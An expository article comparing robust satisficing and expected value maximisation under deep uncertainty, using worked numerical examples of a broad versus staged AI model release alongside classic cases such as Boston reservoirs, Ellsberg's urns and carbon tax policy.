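# Robust satisficing versus expected value for AI deployment decisions under deep uncertainty

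## What are the two rules, and why might they disagree about an AI release?

Robust satisficing and expected value maximisation are two rules for choosing among options when nobody knows how the options will turn out. Engineers, economists and policy analysts have compared them in work on water supply, conservation, investment and climate policy, and people who build and regulate artificial intelligence now face a similar choice. A developer that has trained a model can open it to everybody at once (a broad release), give access in steps and lift the limits as evidence comes in (a staged release), or hold the model back. Before that, the developer had to decide whether to start the training run and how large to make it. A regulator who can approve or block a release has much the same options. Developers and regulators both work from estimates of benefit and harm that they know may be badly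 wrong.

### The two rules

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, with more weight on the likelier ones. Write *a* for an option, *s* for a way the world might turn out, *p(s)* for the probability of *s*, and *v(a, s)* for the value of the outcome when the developer picks *a* and the world turns out as *s*. Then

$$EV(a)=\sum_{s} p(s)\,v(a,s)$$

A developer who follows this rule calculates the sum for each option and chooses the option with the largest sum. When *v* measures how strongly the decision maker prefers an outcome, rather than money or lives, economists call the sum expected utility. Helgeson (2018) explains in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* that calculating the sum first requires listing the options and every contingency that matters, then stating the outcome of each option under each contingency.

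Robust satisficing means choosing the option that meets a performance floor, the worst result the decision maker will accept, under the widest range of errors in the estimates. Helgeson illustrates the idea with a simplified study of Boston's reservoirs, in which the floor is a 95% chance of meeting the city's whole demand for water in any given year. The analysts work backwards from that floor and map the combinations of temperature and rainfall under which the present reservoirs would miss it. They need a model of how the reservoirs respond to the weather, but no climate forecast. Info-gap decision theory, the method of the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, measures the range of errors as the greatest distance between the best estimate and the truth at which an option still reaches the floor.

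### How the best choice on paper can be the fragile one

Suppose a developer expects its new model to help many people and do a little harm through misuse. Both the benefit and the harm grow with the number of people who can use the model and with what it lets them do. The developer's best estimate of the harm per user, meaning the single figure it thinks is closest to the truth, is small, so more users mean a larger net gain and broad release has the highest expected value.

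If the true harm per user is several times the estimate, a broad release multiplies that error by the number of users, and the result can fall far below the floor. A staged release has a lower estimated value because it gives up part of the benefit, but the same error affects fewer people, and the developer can stop. The staged release may therefore stay above the floor across a wide range of errors that would push the broad release below it. Someone who maximises expected value on the best estimate will choose the broad release, and a robust satisficer will choose the staged one, even though they agree about every figure.

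Whether holding the model back is the robust option depends largely on what the decision maker puts into the floor. If the floor is only that the model cause no disaster, holding back meets it easily. If the floor includes something that only a release can deliver, such as enough revenue to keep the company going, holding back misses it even when every estimate is right. The rules can also agree, for instance when the floor is so demanding that only a broad release could meet it.

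Choosing the size of a training run has the same structure. The case for a larger run depends on how much ability the extra computing adds and on whether the developer's safety tests will still work on the stronger model. A mistake about the tests does the most damage when the run is largest.

According to *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022), the central worry behind work on robust decisions is that a policy that is optimal under somebody's best-guess probabilities may be catastrophic under other probabilities that the evidence leaves open. The paper contrasts this worry with the philosopher John Broome's advice on climate change. Broome concedes that the evidence does not fix the probabilities, but thinks policymakers should use their best guesses anyway and maximise expected value. The disagreement is over whether those guesses are good enough to act on.

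### Degrees of not knowing

The debate takes its terms "risk" and "uncertainty" from the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, from calculation or from past records, as an insurer does. He used "uncertainty" for the rest, and thought it usually arose because a situation was too nearly unique to belong to any group. The first release of a model more capable than any before it fits that description well. But Knight wrote that when only a single case is at issue, the difference does not matter for conduct, because a person turns an opinion into odds and treats the odds like any others. So one can accept his distinction and still maximise expected value.

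The RAND study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. Disagreement alone is enough, so a regulator faces deep uncertainty when two experts are each quite sure of the chance that an AI model will help someone build a weapon but give very different figures.

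*Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) makes finer distinctions, with a series of levels between complete certainty, which nobody attains, and complete ignorance. The table gives an example of each level from an AI release.

| Level | What people know | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical uncertainty | Enough to describe the uncertainty adequately in statistical terms | The margin of error on how often a model refuses a fixed set of harmful requests |
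| Scenario uncertainty | A range of possible outcomes, but too little about the mechanisms to give probabilities | Which criminals will take up the model, and for what |
| Recognised ignorance | Neither the relationships at work nor their statistics, and little basis even for scenarios | How an economy changes when AI agents deal mostly with one another |
| Total ignorance | Not even what it is that they do not know | None: to name an example is to leave this level |

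One quantity can involve several levels of uncertainty. A refusal rate has statistical uncertainty from sampling, and non-statistical uncertainty about what users will try after release. Walker and colleagues warn that analysts who attend only to statistical uncertainty are assuming that their model describes the process reasonably well and that their data represent the circumstances in which they will use the model. A small margin of error on a laboratory test offers little reassurance if the public behaves differently from the testers. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest another level, between statistical and scenario uncertainty, for people who can give a range of probabilities but no single figure.

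Imprecise probabilities are sets of probability distributions, used when the evidence does not single out one distribution. A developer might put the chance of serious misuse between one in a thousand and one in twenty, then rank its options by their lowest expected value across the distributions in that range.

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad, regardless of how likely that case is. Regret is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best option for that future. Holding back a model that would have proved harmless carries high regret, and so does releasing one that proves dangerous. Lempert and colleagues sometimes divide regret by what the best option would have achieved, since a $100 shortfall matters more to someone who could have made $200 than to someone who could have made $1 million.

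### Where robust satisficing came from

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald built a theory of statistical decisions on the worst case, and maximin is often named after him. Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, introduced "satisficing" in the 1950s for seeking a good enough outcome instead of the best one, because he was concerned with the effort that thinking takes. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon described two ways for an analyst to cope with a problem too big to solve. The analyst can simplify the world until the optimum becomes computable, or keep more of the real world in the model and accept a good enough decision.

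Ben-Haim shifted the concern from computing to knowledge. He published *Info-Gap Decision Theory* in 2001, with a second edition in 2006, and was still teaching from it in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (Ben-Haim, 2020). RAND's 2003 study dealt with policy over the next century, for which the team thought any single forecast was bound to be wrong. Their method, Robust Decision Making (RDM), uses a computer to generate hundreds to millions of possible futures, tests each option against them, and then searches for futures in which a promising option fails.

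Ben-Haim and the RAND team led by Lempert use "robust" for different tests. Ben-Haim's info-gap analysis measures how large an error an option can tolerate before it falls below a fixed floor. Lempert's team calls a strategy robust if its regret stays small over a wide range of futures. An option can pass one test and fail the other. In a future where every choice turns out badly, the least bad one has no regret but may still be far below the floor.

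The RAND team also favoured plans that change as information arrives. Their example is a firm that launches a product in a test market, expands if it sells, and otherwise revises or cancels it. A staged release of an AI model follows the same pattern. The team warns that decision makers can use a show of flexibility to put off a hard choice or leave it to somebody else, and a staged release has the same weakness.

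### The 2011 proposal

The method had been used mostly by engineers and planners until *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposed it as a general standard of rational choice under what it calls radical uncertainty, where people cannot attach meaningful probabilities to what may happen. Its main example is a seventeen-year-old choosing a college. Standard advice is to score each college on everything that matters, weight the scores, and choose the highest total. But the scores are guesses, the student's interests may change, and some influences, such as the roommate, are unpredictable. The paper recommends asking instead which college would still be satisfactory if the guesses turned out wrong. For example, a department with three relevant biologists could still suit the student if one left, but a department with only one could not.

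Defenders of robust satisficing insist that this comparison involves no probabilities, because the student asks how much can change before the choice goes bad, not how likely the change is. But the example is an easy case, since having three biologists is better than having one, whoever leaves. If one option stays acceptable despite errors about misuse and another stays acceptable despite errors about revenue, somebody must decide how large an error about misuse is equivalent to a given error about revenue. It is hard to see how to do that without some view of which errors are likely.

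Schwartz and colleagues distinguish robust satisficing from Simon's satisficing and from maximin. They read Simon as saying that an ideal reasoner with unlimited powers should still maximise, and that satisficing is what the rest of us can manage. Their answer is that no amount of computing helps when the probabilities cannot be obtained, so robust satisficing is then the right standard for an ideal reasoner too. They call maximin "a kind of cousin", but it protects against the worst outcome, which people sometimes cannot describe, whereas a robust satisficer wants a good enough result across a large number of possible developments.

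They do accept Bayesian methods, which express uncertainty as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, when the decision maker has confidence in the probabilities. They advise working out which of two urns a decision resembles before putting any numbers on it. The urns come from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 work on ambiguity. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People asked to draw a red ball typically prefer the first urn.

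### Which expected value?

Many arguments for robust satisficing, including this one, compare it with expected value computed on a single best estimate. Schwartz and colleagues object, for example, that even a utility function with an allowance for risk depends on "best models" that are probably wrong in unknown ways. That is a fair objection to using one model, but expected value can also be computed across several. A developer with rival models of misuse can estimate the value of a broad release under each and take a weighted average. That average already includes the possibility that harm is ten times the best estimate, so the broad release may lose its lead without any appeal to robustness.

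Lempert and colleagues make a different argument against this wider form in their discussion of climate policy. Analysts had collected whole probability distributions from leading experts and run them through their models. Lempert and colleagues doubted that such probabilities are accurate over a century, and expected each party to a dispute to pick the ones that favoured its own position. These objections concern where the probabilities come from, and they have less force where a developer can check its forecasts within months. Even for the long term, the team allowed the use of probabilities if the analyst also asks how different they would have to be to change the conclusion.

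## How is robustness to model error calculated?

An analyst who has specified how the value of each option depends on an uncertain estimate can calculate how wrong that estimate would have to be before a decision went bad. Info-gap decision theory measures robustness as a distance from the best estimate. Robust Decision Making (RDM) usually measures it as the proportion of simulated futures in which the option does well enough.

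### Distance from the best estimate

An info-gap analysis needs a model of outcomes, a performance floor, and a description of how wrong the best estimate might be. The model is a function *G(a, q)* that gives the value of option *a* when the uncertain quantity is *q*. This quantity can be a single number, such as the chance of an accident, or something larger, such as a probability distribution. *G* can itself be an expected value, in which case the floor, *r*, is the lowest expected value the decision maker will accept.

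A family of sets *Q(h)*, one for each horizon of uncertainty *h*, describes the error. *Q(0)* usually contains only the best estimate. As *h* grows, the set adds values farther from the estimate and drops none, a condition that Ben-Haim calls nesting in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* The horizon has no upper limit because people facing deep uncertainty have a best estimate but do not know how wrong it is, so they cannot confidently name a realistic worst case, as Ben-Haim explains in a chapter of the handbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019).

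The robustness of an option is the largest horizon at which the worst outcome in the set still meets the floor:

$$\hat h(a,r)=\max\Big\{h\ge 0:\ \min_{q\in Q(h)}G(a,q)\ \ge\ r\Big\}$$

An analyst takes one option and a small *h*, and finds the *q* in *Q(h)* that gives the option its worst outcome. If that outcome meets the floor, the analyst increases *h* and repeats the search. The option's robustness is the largest *h* at which its worst outcome still meets the floor. An option that misses the floor even on the best estimate has zero robustness. A robust satisficer calculates this for every option and chooses the most robust one. Some critics call the method a disguised form of maximin because it uses a worst case, but a maximin user fixes *h* in advance, while an info-gap user fixes the floor.

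In an example from Ben-Haim's chapter, a force *F* moves the plate of an electric switch by a distance *F/K*, where *K* is the stiffness of the device. The stiffness varies in manufacture because it depends on the exact shape of some parts. The designer has an estimate of it, *K̃*, and a rough scale for the error, *s*, and needs the plate to move at least a distance *x*. The worst switch at horizon *h* is the stiffest, with stiffness *K̃ + sh*. Setting its movement equal to *x* and solving for *h* gives a robustness of *(F/x − K̃)/s*, or zero if that is negative. With Ben-Haim's figures (*F/s* = 3 and *K̃/s* = 1), the estimated movement is 3. The robustness is 0.5 if the designer needs a movement of 2, and 2 if she needs only 1.

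### A release decision in numbers

Take a developer choosing between a broad and a staged release of one AI model, with invented figures. A broad release brings a benefit of 100, in whatever unit the developer uses, and by the developer's best estimate it carries a 1% chance of a severe incident that costs 2,000. A staged release brings only 60, and the estimated chance of the same incident is 0.2%. On these estimates the expected values are

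$$EV(\text{broad})=100-0.01\times 2000=80,\qquad EV(\text{staged})=60-0.002\times 2000=56$$

and someone who maximises expected value on the best estimate releases broadly.

Now suppose that the benefits and the cost of the incident are right and only the two chances are in doubt. Let the true chance be anything up to (1 + *h*) times the estimate, so that *h* = 1 allows for a chance twice as high as the developer thinks and *h* = 4 for one five times as high. Expected value falls as the chance rises, so the worst case in each set is the highest chance it contains. At horizon *h* the worst expected values are 80 − 20*h* for the broad release and 56 − 4*h* for the staged one. Setting each equal to the floor *r* and solving for *h* gives

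$$\hat h(\text{broad},r)=\frac{80-r}{20},\qquad \hat h(\text{staged},r)=\frac{56-r}{4}$$

or zero where the result would be negative.

A floor of 0 means that the release must not do more harm than good on average. The broad release then has a robustness of 4, because it breaks even when the chance of an incident is 5%, five times the estimate. The staged release has a robustness of 14, because it breaks even at 3%, fifteen times the estimate.

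| Floor | Robustness of broad release | Robustness of staged release |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 56 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 3 | 9 |
| 0 | 4 | 14 |

The floor in this example applies to the average outcome, recalculated with the true chance of the incident in place of the estimated one. But if the incident happens, the developer ends up at −1,900 after a broad release and −1,940 after a staged one. A developer that could not survive one such incident would want a different requirement, such as a limit on the chance of the incident itself. With a limit of 2%, the broad release has a robustness of 1 and the staged release has a robustness of 9.

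### What lowering the floor buys

Robustness rises down the table. Ben-Haim proved that raising the floor never increases robustness in any info-gap analysis, assuming only that the sets are nested. If the worst outcome within some horizon meets a floor of 40, it also meets a floor of 20. Every horizon that passes at the higher floor therefore passes at the lower one, so the largest passing horizon at the lower floor is at least as large.

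The slope of the curve shows how much guaranteed performance a decision maker gives up for more robustness. Each extra unit of *h* lowers the guaranteed expected value of the broad release by 20 units and that of the staged release by only 4. In the switch example, the trade-off varies along the curve. Lowering the required movement from 3 to 2 adds half a unit of robustness, and lowering it from 2 to 1 adds one and a half. A decision maker who has not settled on a floor can use the slopes to see where lowering it slightly would add a lot of robustness.

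An option has no robustness if the decision maker sets the floor at the outcome that the best estimate predicts. At a floor of 80, any underestimate of the chance puts the broad release below the floor. The proof requires that the worst outcome keeps getting worse as the horizon widens. A guaranteed payment of 30 doesn't meet this condition because its outcome can't get worse, so its robustness at a floor of 30 is unlimited.

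Ben-Haim concludes that a model's predictions are a poor basis for design and planning decisions, since they have no robustness to errors in the model. This conclusion goes further than the theorem. The staged release also has zero robustness at its own predicted value of 56, as does every option whose outcome can get worse, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one option to another. A developer who chooses the broad release for its high estimate also doesn't have to require a value of 80. If she needs 60, the broad release has a robustness of 1 and the staged release has none.

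The argument against choosing on the best estimate depends on the curves crossing. The broad release has a higher predicted value but loses value five times as fast as the horizon grows, so the curves cross at a floor of 50 and a horizon of 1.5, where the true chances are 2.5% and 0.5% and both options are worth exactly 50. A developer who maximises expected value on the best estimate chooses the broad release whatever the floor is. A robust satisficer chooses it only when the floor is between 50 and 80, and chooses the staged release below 50. Above 80, neither option meets the floor even if the estimates are perfect. The curves would not cross if the staged release brought a benefit of 90. Its predicted value would then be 86, and it would be the more robust option at every floor that either could meet.

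Ben-Haim's lecture notes describe the same pattern for an animal deciding whether to leave its feeding patch. Suppose its best estimate favours moving, even after subtracting the energy the journey takes. The animal is certain to use that energy but can only guess how much food it will find. If it needs only a moderate amount of energy to survive, staying tolerates larger errors in its estimates. If it needs nearly as much as it expects to gain by moving, it has to move.

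Crossing robustness curves also explain why a new technology with better predicted results can be the worse choice. Ben-Haim argues this with a non-numerical example that compares two hypothetical ways of supervising nuclear weapons in a democracy. One uses present technology and relies mainly on people. The other uses automated sensors and artificial intelligence to assess threats and control access. Experts predict that the new system will be safer and more dependable, but they understand it less well. If the present system only just meets the safety requirements, a small error could make it fall short, so the new system is probably more robust. If the present system meets them with plenty to spare, it is probably more robust, despite the prediction. Instead of calculating a horizon of uncertainty, Ben-Haim judges robustness by signs such as backup safety features and the ability to recover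 quickly after a failure. This gives at best a ranking of the options, and two experts could easily weigh the signs differently.

### What counts as an equal error

Comparing 4 with 14 assumes that one unit of *h* stands for an equally serious error in both estimates. Here it stands for the same multiple of each estimate, and the developer may have reasons to doubt that this is equally serious for both. For example, the 0.2% estimate for the staged release depends on the limits working, and the developer may never have tested them against determined users.

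When one estimate is less reliable than another, Ben-Haim lets its errors grow *η* times as fast. The lecture notes use this to explain why people who bet on Ellsberg's urns tend to prefer the known mixture whichever colour wins, a preference that no single estimate of the unknown mixture can justify. The unknown urn may seem to offer slightly better odds on one colour, but its curve falls so steeply that the advantage disappears at a very small horizon.

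In the release example, suppose the true chance for the staged release may be up to (1 + *ηh*) times the estimate. The staged release's robustness is then (56 − *r*)/(4*η*), or 14/*η* at a floor of 0. At that floor, it remains more robust than the broad release only while *η* is below 3.5.

At *η* = 5 the two estimates may be off by the same number of percentage points. The robustness of the staged release is (56 − *r*)/20 and that of the broad release is (80 − *r*)/20, so the broad release is more robust at every floor it can meet. For example, if thieves could copy the model from the developer's servers, they would add about the same chance of an incident under either release, because limits on customers would not stop them. Errors about how often customers misuse the model are more likely to be proportional to the estimates, since a staged release exposes the model to fewer customers.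 So the staged release is the robust choice at a floor of 0 only if the developer thinks its errors are mostly proportional. The developer cannot use the info-gap function to decide this, because it has to describe the errors before calculating robustness.

### Counting futures

To apply RDM's measure to the release decision, suppose the analyst simulates six futures, where the true chance of an incident is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times the estimate. The regret figures in the table compare only these two releases.

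| Error factor | Value of broad release | Value of staged release | Regret of broad release | Regret of staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 56 | 0 | 24 |
| 2 | 60 | 52 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 20 | 44 | 24 | 0 |
| 8 | −60 | 28 | 88 | 0 |
| 16 | −220 | −4 | 216 | 0 |
| 32 | −540 | −68 | 472 | 0 |

At a floor of 0, the broad release passes in 3 of the 6 futures and the staged release in 4. Both measures rank the staged release higher, but the gap here is much narrower than the gap between 4 and 14. Much of this narrowing comes from the choice of futures. If the analyst had simulated every whole-number factor from 1 to 32, the broad release would have passed in 5 of the 32 futures and the staged release in 15.

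When only one number is uncertain and larger errors are always worse, the count and the distance cannot rank two options in opposite orders, though the count can produce ties. They can disagree when several things are uncertain. One option might fail after a small error in a single direction but survive almost any other error, while another fails only after a moderate error in any direction. The first would have lower info-gap robustness but could still pass in more of the simulated futures.

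Measuring robustness by counting implicitly assigns weights to the things counted. Mogensen and Thorstad trace RDM's approach to Martin Starr's "domain criterion" from the 1960s, under which one chooses the option that is best under the largest number of possible probability assignments. They also describe a 1972 paper in which Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta measured robustness as the share of acceptable long-run plans that a first decision leaves open, and noted that this is the same as expected utility if one treats all the plans as equally likely and scores an acceptable plan 1 and any other plan 0.

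If the analyst scores the options by regret, she also has to set a limit on how much regret is acceptable. With a limit of 25, the staged release passes in all six futures and the broad release in three. With a limit of 20, the staged release passes in five and the broad release in two. Mogensen and Thorstad found no rule in the RDM literature for setting the limit, and suppose that RDM users must choose their own. At factors of 16 and 32, the staged release has no regret but still falls below the floor of 0.

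### RDM step by step: carbon taxes and subsidies

A real robust decision making (RDM) study has many uncertain quantities. Before simulating any futures, the analysts agree with the decision makers on the aims, options and uncertainties, and build or borrow a model that connects them. After finding the conditions under which each option does badly, they set out the trade-offs and use the results to improve the options or look for new futures that might overturn the conclusion. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the purpose as improving decisions rather than predictions.

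*Carrots and sticks for new technology* (Robalino and Lempert, 2000), an early example, examines whether governments that tax carbon emissions should also subsidise low-emission energy. Standard economics favours the tax alone unless something in the market fails. But the first buyers of a new technology may help others, without being paid for it, by lowering its cost and showing how well it works. Nobody knew how large these benefits were.

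Their model simulates many producers, each choosing among high-, medium- and low-emission energy and then deciding how much to use. The producers differ in how they weigh cost against performance and in how much they dislike risk. They learn about a technology by asking others who have tried it, and its cost may fall as more of them adopt it. Energy costs and climate damage feed back into economic growth.

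Robalino and Lempert compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two, each of which adjusted to events. The tax started at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5% a year, but dropped back to its starting level if the world economy stopped growing. The subsidy covered 40% of the cost of low-emission technology. It ended when that technology reached half the market, or after 15 years if it had not reached a fifth. They chose these settings by searching for the best tax and the best subsidy with every parameter set to its average value. So the study began with policies tuned to something like a best estimate, then tested how well they performed at other parameter values.

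Robalino and Lempert took plausible ranges for the model's more than 40 parameters from published work where they could. They kept only combinations that reproduced the energy market and emissions of 1995 and did not let a technology grow from 1% to 50% of the market in less than 20 years, which would be faster than any energy technology on record. A computer search found 1,611 such combinations. Over the century, these produced yearly carbon emissions ranging from about 1 billion tons to over 30 billion.

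The results varied in too many ways to interpret directly, so the team fitted a statistical model to the 1,611 combinations to find which parameters most affected whether low-emission energy would have more than a fifth of the market in 2045. The main four were how fast costs fall with use, how much producers learn from one another, how much they dislike risk, and how varied their preferences are. The team added a fifth, the severity of climate damage, and ran the policies on a grid of values for all five, holding every other parameter at its average. Later RDM studies usually find the important parameters with algorithms that search all the runs for the conditions under which a policy fails.

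Each policy's score was its regret, measured in the present value of world economic output from 1995 to 2045. The tax alone had the least regret where the side benefits of early adoption were all small, as standard economics predicts. Once those benefits were more than negligible, combining the tax with the subsidy did better. Variety in preferences mattered a good deal because it produced a group of keen early buyers whom the subsidy could reach cheaply, but beyond a certain level more variety made no difference. The combination did best when producers' aversion to risk was very low or very high, and the tax alone did best in between. The subsidy alone was never workable.

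Robalino and Lempert then asked what a policymaker would have to believe in order to prefer the combination. They varied the probability that the side benefits are negligible, spread the rest of the probability evenly over the other cases, did the same for climate damage, and calculated which policy had the higher expected value each time. To prefer the combination, a policymaker needed to put the probability that the side benefits were important at only about a third. This method runs an expected value calculation backwards, starting with a choice and finding the probabilities that would justify it. It helps when people disagree, because someone who puts the probability at 40% and someone who puts it at 80% can support the same policy. A different spread of the remaining probability would change the threshold.

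The grid had covered only five parameters, and the conclusion might have failed when others varied. The team therefore finished with a computer search of about 5,000 points across the full parameter ranges, looking for cases in which the tax alone did better. They found such cases where producers learned nothing from one another, where they learned little and all had the same preferences, and where energy costs had no effect on growth. At some other points, results varied too much between runs for the team to tell which policy did better. The paper acknowledges that such a search cannot rule out other exceptions.

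Robalino and Lempert called their models and data very crude. They could compare their figures for falling costs with real technologies, and found that an effect one sixth the size of the estimate for gas turbines was enough to justify a subsidy if producers were varied and disliked risk. They had no real-world data to check how producers learn from one another, and thought their model of it was almost certainly a poor picture of actual networks. In earlier work, they had tied climate damage to each year's emissions instead of to the carbon dioxide that had built up in the air, and the combination had looked less attractive. A search over parameter values cannot find that kind of mistake, because all 1,611 futures use the same damage formula.

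## When does more robustness mean a better chance of success?

At a floor of 0, the staged release in the running example has a robustness of 14 and the broad release has a robustness of 4. These figures alone do not show that the staged release is more likely to meet the floor, because robustness is a distance from the best estimate and is calculated without probabilities. *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (Ben-Haim, 2014) gives conditions, for certain kinds of decision, under which the more robust of two options is also more likely to meet the floor. This is called the proxy property. When it holds, a decision maker who cannot estimate the probability of success can still maximise it by maximising robustness.

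### Why the two rankings can disagree

Ben-Haim accepts that robustness and probability can rank options differently. An option's robustness is the size of the largest error set in which the option meets the floor at every value of the uncertain quantity. The option may also meet the floor at values outside that set. Those values add nothing to its robustness but may be very probable, so a less robust option can have the better chance of success.

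Ben-Haim reports that Lior Davidovitch showed in 2009 that a proxy theorem needs very strict conditions. Ben-Haim looked for conditions strict enough to prove such a theorem but loose enough to cover many practical decisions.

### Coherence

His most general theorem concerns a single uncertain number and a loss that moves in only one direction as that number grows. The release example fits because a higher chance of an incident always makes a release worse. The theorem also requires that the error sets grow without jumps and that both options have positive, finite robustness. Under these conditions, the more robust option is also more likely to meet the floor if and only if the error sets and the unknown probability distribution are "coherent".

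Each option has a break-even value, the highest value of the uncertain number at which it still meets the floor. The error sets and the distribution are coherent if the option with more probability below its break-even value also has more room between the highest value in its error set and its break-even value. The room is measured with the horizon set at either option's robustness.

The theorem's coherence condition comes close to restating its conclusion, that robustness and probability of success rank the options the same way. This is because the probability below the break-even value is the probability of success, and a lemma in Ben-Haim's proof implies that the option with more room is the more robust one. Checking coherence directly requires knowing which option is likelier to succeed, which is what the decision maker wanted to find out. The theorem therefore helps only where partial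 knowledge of the distribution is enough to establish coherence.

Ben-Haim works through several such cases. In one, an investor divides money among risky assets whose payoffs follow a normal distribution. The investor's error sets are coherent with that distribution if they are centred near the true average payoffs and their shape roughly reflects which payoffs vary most and which vary together. So the investor doesn't need to know the distribution itself. Ben-Haim also constructs a case in which coherence fails because the error sets widen as the decision variable increases while the true distribution narrows. He acknowledges that many distributions are not coherent with the sets in his examples.

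### Errors that do not depend on the choice

Coherence always holds if neither the error sets nor the distribution depends on which option the decision maker picks. In Ben-Haim's foraging example, the other site is just as rich whether the animal leaves early or late, so whichever choice more robustly meets its energy needs is also at least as likely to keep it alive.

When the same uncertain number affects every option, and a higher number is worse for each, an option with a higher break-even value succeeds whenever one with a lower value does. It also succeeds when the number falls between the two break-even values, where the other option fails. Its chance of success is therefore at least as high, whatever the number's probability distribution.

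An AI developer could use this result if a single error affected both releases. Suppose the developer has misjudged how many criminals want to use the model, and the mistake multiplies both estimated chances of an incident by the same factor. The broad release still meets a floor of 0 if that factor is as high as 5, and the staged release if it is as high as 15, so the staged release is at least as likely to succeed. Now suppose the developer has overlooked the risk that thieves copy the model, which adds the same number of percentage points to both chances. The broad release still meets the floor with up to 4 extra points and the staged release with up to 2.8, so the broad release is at least as likely to succeed. Which release is at least as likely to succeed therefore depends on the kind of mistake the developer has made.

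If both mistakes are possible, there are two uncertain numbers. Ben-Haim handles problems with many uncertainties by combining them into one number, such as the total payoff of an investment. This often meets the theorems' requirement of a single uncertain number. But the total value of a release depends on which release the developer chooses, so its distribution differs between the options and independence no longer holds.

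### Errors on a common scale

A different theorem covers errors that do depend on the choice, if one transformation gives them the same distribution for every option. Ben-Haim calls this standardisation. For example, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns any normal distribution into the standard normal distribution. He then builds the error sets from the transformed errors, so a horizon of 2 means two standard units for every option. Robustness measured this way always ranks options in the same order as the probability of success.

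The decision maker needs to know the centre and spread of each option's errors, or at least how these compare between options. She doesn't need to know the family of distributions, because the same transformation standardises both normal and uniform ones. She therefore needs less information than a full probability distribution, but much more than the "best estimate and nothing else" from which an info-gap analysis starts.

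The result also requires that the outcome have a limit on only one side. Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, shows that robustness is usually not a proxy for success when the outcome must stay between two limits. Suppose a developer needs enough users to pay for a service but not so many that its staff cannot review reports of abuse. Under one plan, the expected number of users is one standard deviation from each limit. Under another, it is 0.9 standard deviations from one limit and five from the other. The first plan is more robust because robustness counts only the nearer limit. But if the errors are normally distributed, the first plan succeeds about 68% of the time and the second about 82%.

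### The release decision with probabilities

Suppose the ratio of the true chance of an incident to the estimated chance is lognormal with a median of 1, so the true chance is as likely to be above the estimate as below it. If the standard deviation of the ratio's natural logarithm is 1, the true chance lies between about 0.37 and 2.7 times the estimate roughly two thirds of the time.

An option that breaks even at *b* times its estimate meets the floor with probability

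$$P(\text{success})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln b}{\sigma}\right)$$

where *σ* is the log-standard deviation and *Φ* gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. Success still means meeting the floor on average, so an incident may happen anyway. At a floor of 0, *b* is 5 for the broad release and 15 for the staged one. The table gives the probability of success at several floors, with *σ* = 1 for the broad release.

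| Floor | Broad release | Staged release, *σ* = 1 | Staged release, *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 65.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 56 | 78.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 82.0% | 82.0% | 67.7% |
| 40 | 86.4% | 94.6% | 79.0% |
| 20 | 91.7% | 98.9% | 87.5% |
| 0 | 94.6% | 99.7% | 91.2% |

When both estimates are equally reliable, the proxy property holds, so the more robust release is also more likely to meet the floor. That is the staged release when the floor is below 50 and the broad release when it is above 50. Someone using maximin with a horizon of 3 would choose the staged release whatever the floor, because its worst expected value at that horizon is 44, compared with 20 for the broad release. At a floor of 70, the staged release cannot succeed, while the broad release succeeds about two times in three. Ben-Haim points out that whenever the proxy property holds, robust satisficing is at least as likely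 as maximin to meet the floor.

The ranking reverses if the staged estimate is less reliable. With a log-standard deviation of 2, the staged release's chance of meeting a floor of 0 falls to about 91.2%, below the broad release's 94.6%. The broad release is then more likely to meet any floor it can meet at all. An info-gap analysis could still rank the staged release higher, even with some allowance for the weaker estimate. If the developer lets the staged release's errors grow twice as fast, its robustness at a floor of 0 falls from 14 to 7, still above the broad release's 4.

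The error sets in that analysis have the wrong shape for lognormal errors. If the developer measures errors on a logarithmic scale, in units of each option's own standard deviation, the broad release has a robustness of 1.61 and the staged release 1.35, which ranks them in the same order as their probabilities of success. At a floor of 0, the staged release keeps its advantage if its log-standard deviation is less than about 1.7 times that of the broad release, so the developer only needs to know the ratio of the two spreads. The calculation assumes that neither estimate is biased. If the limits on a staged release are weaker than the developer thinks, so that the median true chance is three times the estimate, its chance of success drops to 94.6% even with a log-standard deviation of 1, and it loses its advantage.

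### Fixing a target and minimising fragility

Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, use the same name for a different calculation, which has become popular in operations research. The decision maker has data, sets a target for the expected loss, and looks for the decision whose loss rises above the target most slowly as the truth moves away from the data:

$$\min_{x,\;k\ge 0}\ k\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,z)]-\tau\ \le\ k\,d(P,\hat P)\quad\text{for every distribution }P$$

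Here *x* is the decision, *z* the uncertain quantity, *ℓ* the loss and *τ* the target. *P̂* is the distribution of the data, and *d* measures how far another distribution *P* is from it, usually by the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far. The number *k* is the decision's fragility. The condition must also hold when *P* = *P̂*, where the distance is zero, so the decision has to meet the target on the data.

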